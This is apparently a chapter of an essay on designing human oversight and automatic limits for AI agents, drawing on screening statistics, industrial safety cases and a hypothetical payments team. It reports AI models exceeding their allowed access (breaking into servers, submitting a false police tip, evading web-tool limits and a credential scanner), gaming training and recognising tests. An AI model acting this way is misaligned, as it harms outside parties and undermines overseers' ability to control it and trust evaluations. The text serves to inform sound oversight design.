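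Airport screening shows how large that difference can be. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover testers from the US Department of Homeland Security had carried mock weapons or explosives past checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Projected images test whether a screener recognises a weapon on the screen, while the undercover testers also tested the body scanners, hand searches and the rest of the checkpoint.

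### What 30 out of 30 proves

Suppose the overseer catches all 30 of the planted reports in a test. If the true miss rate is *m*, the chance of that result is

(1 − *m*)³⁰.

The chance of a perfect score is 55% if the miss rate is 2%, 21% if it is 5% and 4% if it is 10%. A perfect score therefore makes a miss rate above 10% unlikely, but is consistent with one of 5%. With ten seriously false reports a day, a 5% miss rate would let one through every two days on average.

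As a rule of thumb, if the overseer catches all *n* planted reports, the upper limit on the miss rate is about 3/*n*. To show that the miss rate is below 1%, the overseer would need to catch about 300 in a row, which would take more than a year at one planted report per working day. Misses widen the range of plausible rates. If the overseer catches 27 out of 30, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 2% to 27%.

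The team could get its answer sooner by planting more reports each day, but that would change what it measures. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images resembling X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when one in 100 did.

Experts show the same effect. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe added known cancer cases to the normal workload of radiologists who screen for breast cancer, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed 30% of them, but missed 12% when they viewed the same cases in a set where half showed cancer.

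Planting one false report a day raises the share of the payments team's reports that are false from 5% to about 5.5%, so the test stays close to ordinary conditions. Planting twenty a day would raise it to nearly 14%, so the overseer would probably do better in the test than on a normal day. If the agents improve until only one report in 200 is false, even one planted report a day will double the rate.

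Wolfe and colleagues later found that people missed fewer rare targets after a short burst of searching for frequent ones with feedback. So the team could start the day with a few minutes of practice on old false reports, and leave the practice out of its statistics.

### Agents that recognise a test

The team may also want to test the agents, for example by giving them a task they can't complete and seeing whether they admit it. If an agent recognises some of these tests and reports honestly on them, the measured rate of false reports will be too low. For example, if the true rate is 5% and the agent recognises 60% of the tests, the team would measure 2%.

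This has already made some results unusable. In the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic left out the full results from a set of extreme scenarios because the model often wrote that it was in a test. Anthropic expected that the model knew this even when it didn't say so, and did not trust its behaviour to be representative.

Agents can also mistake real work for a test. In the incidents with outside systems, the prompts had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. To find out how much this mattered, Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still attacked the systems. For that model, at least, believing it was in a simulation doesn't fully explain what it did.

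The payments team can make its tests harder to recognise by building them from real tasks, with the same prompts, tools and code. It can also compare the test results with those of its random audits of ordinary work. If the tests show 2% and the audits 5%, the agents may be recognising the tests, or the tests may be too easy. Either way, the audits give the better estimate of what the overseer will face.

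### How much may rest on a person

After estimating how often a safeguard fails, a plant still has to decide how much should depend on that safeguard. After investigating the Milford Haven explosion, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) recommended in 1997 that "ultimate plant safety should not rely on operator response" to a control system alarm. A former HSE inspector, who quotes the recommendation on the website Human Factors 101, explains that a person has to detect the alarm, diagnose the cause, work out a response and carry it out correctly and in time. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, all four succeed only about 81% of the time, even with perfect equipment.

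Regulators limit how much credit a plant can take for such a response. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* caps the risk reduction from a normal safety alarm at a factor of ten, equivalent to a 10% probability of failure on demand. The cap applies to the whole chain of sensor, alarm, person and valve, so a better sensor doesn't raise it. A plant can claim more if it designs and manages the alarm and the response together as a safety instrumented system, the category that includes automatic shutdowns, and meets the stricter standard for such systems.

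The payments team can use this limit to work out what other protection it needs. Suppose that 20 times a year, some server would still be running the old version when the evening batch starts, and that the team will accept one double charging every five years. It then has to reduce the risk by a factor of 100. The version alarm and the overseer's response together count for at most a factor of ten, which leaves two double chargings a year. The other factor of ten has to come from something that needs no response from the overseer, such as having the card processor reject a second charge with the same order number.

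A program that kept the batch from starting when a server reported an old version would help, but the team couldn't count on it for the second factor of ten because it would rely on the same version numbers as the alarm.

A factor of ten is also too high for much of the oversight described so far. The monitor and the overseer's check together miss 28% of seriously false reports, so they reduce the number that get through by a factor of 3.6. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, testers refused 13.6% of the commands, a reduction by a factor of less than 1.2. The team should plan with numbers like these until its own tests show better results.

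### The missing trip at Toledo

A trip is an automatic action that puts equipment in a safe state when a measurement passes a limit. At Toledo, a trip could have closed the naphtha feed valve when the liquid level in the tower got too high. Instead, the refinery relied on alarms and the operators' response to them, relief valves, and shutdown systems at the furnaces. CSB points out that the relief valves protected the tower from excess pressure but did not stop liquid from leaving through a side pipe, and that the furnace systems could act only after liquid had entered the fuel gas piping.

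The refinery may once have planned such a trip. According to a comment in the project's documents, automatic closure of the valve was "good design", but the scenario required only a relief valve. The 2016 review team behind that comment had not considered that naphtha could overflow into the fuel gas drum.

That happened in 2019. Operators closed the valve before any liquid reached the furnaces, and the refinery added no automatic safeguard afterwards. Their success was weak evidence that the arrangement worked, though it could easily have looked like proof. By the same calculation as for the planted reports, one success in one attempt rules out only failure rates above 95%.

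Employees at Toledo also had stop-work authority, the right to halt any work they considered unsafe, and qualified operators could shut down a whole unit. On the morning of the fire, an outside operator watching a shaking pipe in another unit radioed, "Somebody needs to make a call out here ASAP." A fitting broke off about 25 minutes later. The unit's emergency shutdown came too late to prevent the leak, which led to the day's later upsets.

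That evening, one control room operator saw the situation as a "normal upset" and thought the crew could bring it under control. The night coordinator, who later called shutting down the refinery "a very easy decision", gave the order as soon as liquid was known to be in the furnaces, but by then it was too late.

The CSB considers stop-work authority important but calls it a last resort, because using it requires one person to contradict a group during a stressful event. It recommended that the refinery's new owner both adopt a clear stop-work policy, with regular training and an emphasis on alarm floods, and install engineered safeguards against overfilling that do not rely solely on people.

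One change since the fire limits how far the naphtha valve can open. On the evening of the fire, more than 18,700 barrels a day flowed through it, while the fuel gas drum could drain only about 9,800 into a closed system. The valve can now pass about 10,000 barrels a day instead of an estimated 30,000. Even if an operator opens it at the wrong moment, the flow will be close to what the drain can remove.

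### A false tip and 81 days

Limits of this kind matter most when nobody notices a mistake for a long time. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of action that Claude took on real websites and servers. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its web tool. Anthropic says the known cases had minimal real-world impact.

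The false police tip is the clearest case of slow detection. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it submitted a form saying it might have information about a case. The police learned of this from Anthropic on 7 October, 81 days later, and then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. The spam marking kept the tip from reaching a detective, and Anthropic's oversight played no part in that.

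The 81 days include the time Anthropic took both to find the tip and to report it. Rijo (2026) explains in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that most of the cases came from a review of old transcripts that began in July. The review started with security tests and looked for the most serious incidents first, which is sensible but leaves less serious ones until last.

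Even a search for serious incidents can miss some. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three break-ins. The scan missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found these transcripts in August while collecting material for METR, and discovered a fourth break-in, which dated from January.

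After the October findings, Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it has confirmed that its new monitoring catches such behaviour reliably. This covers even evaluations in which nothing went wrong, but it seems justified because nobody yet knows how many cases the old monitoring missed. Setting a condition for restoring access also means the decision won't depend on how people feel after a few quiet weeks.

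The evidence published so far isn't enough to meet that condition. Anthropic says the new tool blocked every case in the report, but Rijo notes that the report doesn't give the number of cases. If there were a dozen, blocking all of them would still be compatible with a miss rate of about 20%. If Anthropic designed the tool with those cases in mind, the result would be even weaker evidence of how it handles new ones.

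Anthropic has also built a trip for its security evaluations. A classifier checks for attempts to escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an action, it blocks that action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Because the agent has already stopped by then, a slow human response does less damage. For training, Anthropic modified the classifier to avoid rewarding models for evading it.

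### Limits for the payments agents

The payments team can't count on finding every fault quickly. Suppose an agent starts issuing four duplicate $70 refunds a day. The loss is $280 if the nightly comparison catches this on the first night, but $22,680 if detection takes 81 days. The team can reduce the loss by detecting faults sooner or by limiting what an undetected fault can do.

The table gives examples with invented settings. Each limit takes effect without a decision by the agent, and all but the last can also take effect without the overseer.

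| Limit | Setting | What happens | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | All agents together can refund $6,000 a day | The card processor rejects further refunds | Request a refund above the limit on a test account |
| Delay | Refunds go out only after the nightly match with customers' complaints | An unmatched refund waits for a person | Plant a refund for the wrong customer |
| Deletion | Deleted records stay in storage for 30 days | The team can restore them | Restore a few and compare them with the originals |
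| Automatic halt | A refund appears that no logged tool call explains | The agents lose access to refunds | Issue an unlogged refund on a test account |
| Stop all agents | Anyone on the team can use it at any time | Every agent loses access to the payments service | Use it once a month and time the last action |

The spending limit has to apply to all agents and refunds together. If it applied only to each refund, an agent could split a large refund into small ones, much as OpenAI's model split a credential to get it past a scanner. A $6,000 limit leaves room above a normal day's $4,200 but caps the loss from a runaway agent.

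Delaying an agent's actions and saving earlier states make mistakes reversible, which gives the overseer time. In February, Anthropic saw signs that Claude Mythos Preview was learning to game its training, so it went back to a saved copy from three days earlier and changed the training environments before continuing. But nobody can take back an email or a police tip once someone has read it, so the team should require approval before an agent sends such messages, or have it write to a test address.

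The team should stop the agents by revoking their access instead of sending them a message. A message works only if the agent reads it and complies, and it may not reach subagents or programs that are already running. The monthly test should include a harmless background program, so the team can see whether revoking access stops it too.

The right to stop all agents should come with a written trigger for alarm floods, because the people at Toledo who could have stopped the refinery kept expecting to regain control. Six alarms take an hour to check, so the team could agree that when more than six are waiting, software pauses every agent until the overseer has caught up. An hour's pause delays about 25 reports, which is less disruptive than shutting down a refinery, so the team can set a low threshold, and nobody should have to justify a stop that turns out to be unnecessary.

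If automatic halts still come too often, the team can borrow two-out-of-three voting from industrial plants, many of which install three sensors and shut down only when at least two detect a problem. If each sensor gives a false signal 1% of the time, independently of the others, two or more do so at once only about 0.03% of the time. Voting reduces missed signals in the same way. The benefit shrinks if the signals share a weakness.

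### When people make a reliable system worse

We have assumed so far that a person adds some protection, though less than people tend to hope. But some researchers argue that when automation is reliable enough, human intervention can add delays and errors that make the combined result worse.

The Three Mile Island accident supports the use of automatic safeguards. The emergency pumps that replaced the reactor's lost water started automatically about two minutes into the accident. The core would probably have stayed covered if the operators had left the pumps alone.

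In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, a person and an AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to reduce performance when the AI was better than the person, and to improve it when the person was better.

A simple calculation shows why. Let *e* be the share of automatic decisions that are wrong. Suppose a reviewer reverses wrong decisions with probability *c* and right ones with probability *w*. The reviewer reduces the number of errors only if

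*ec* > (1 − *e*)*w*.

If 10% of the decisions are wrong and the reviewer corrects half of those, the reviewer helps overall as long as they reverse fewer than 5.6% of the right ones. If only 1% are wrong, the limit is about 0.5%. A reviewer who reverses 1% of the right decisions is therefore useful in the first case and harmful in the second, even though their skill is the same in both.

The inequality treats both kinds of error as equally harmful, but for agents they often aren't. Wrongly stopping a refund makes a customer wait a day, while wrongly overruling an automatic halt may let an agent go on sending money to the wrong people. The objection is therefore much stronger against letting people overrule a safeguard than against letting them stop an agent. The operators at Three Mile Island overruled a safeguard, as did the reviewers at Anthropic who dismissed correct flags on flawed training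 environments.

After the accident, the NRC told plants with the same type of reactor not to turn off the emergency pumps until they had run for at least 20 minutes and the water measured at least 50°F (28°C) below its boiling point, unless other pumps had taken over. The payments team could adopt a similar rule, under which anyone can stop an agent for any reason, but restarting one after an automatic halt requires a second person and a record the agent can't write, such as the card processor's list.

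The rule works only where stopping is the safe choice, and stopping may not be safe for an agent halfway through a deployment or a transfer of customer records. For jobs like that, the team has to decide before the agent starts what a halt should do, then test that the halt does it.
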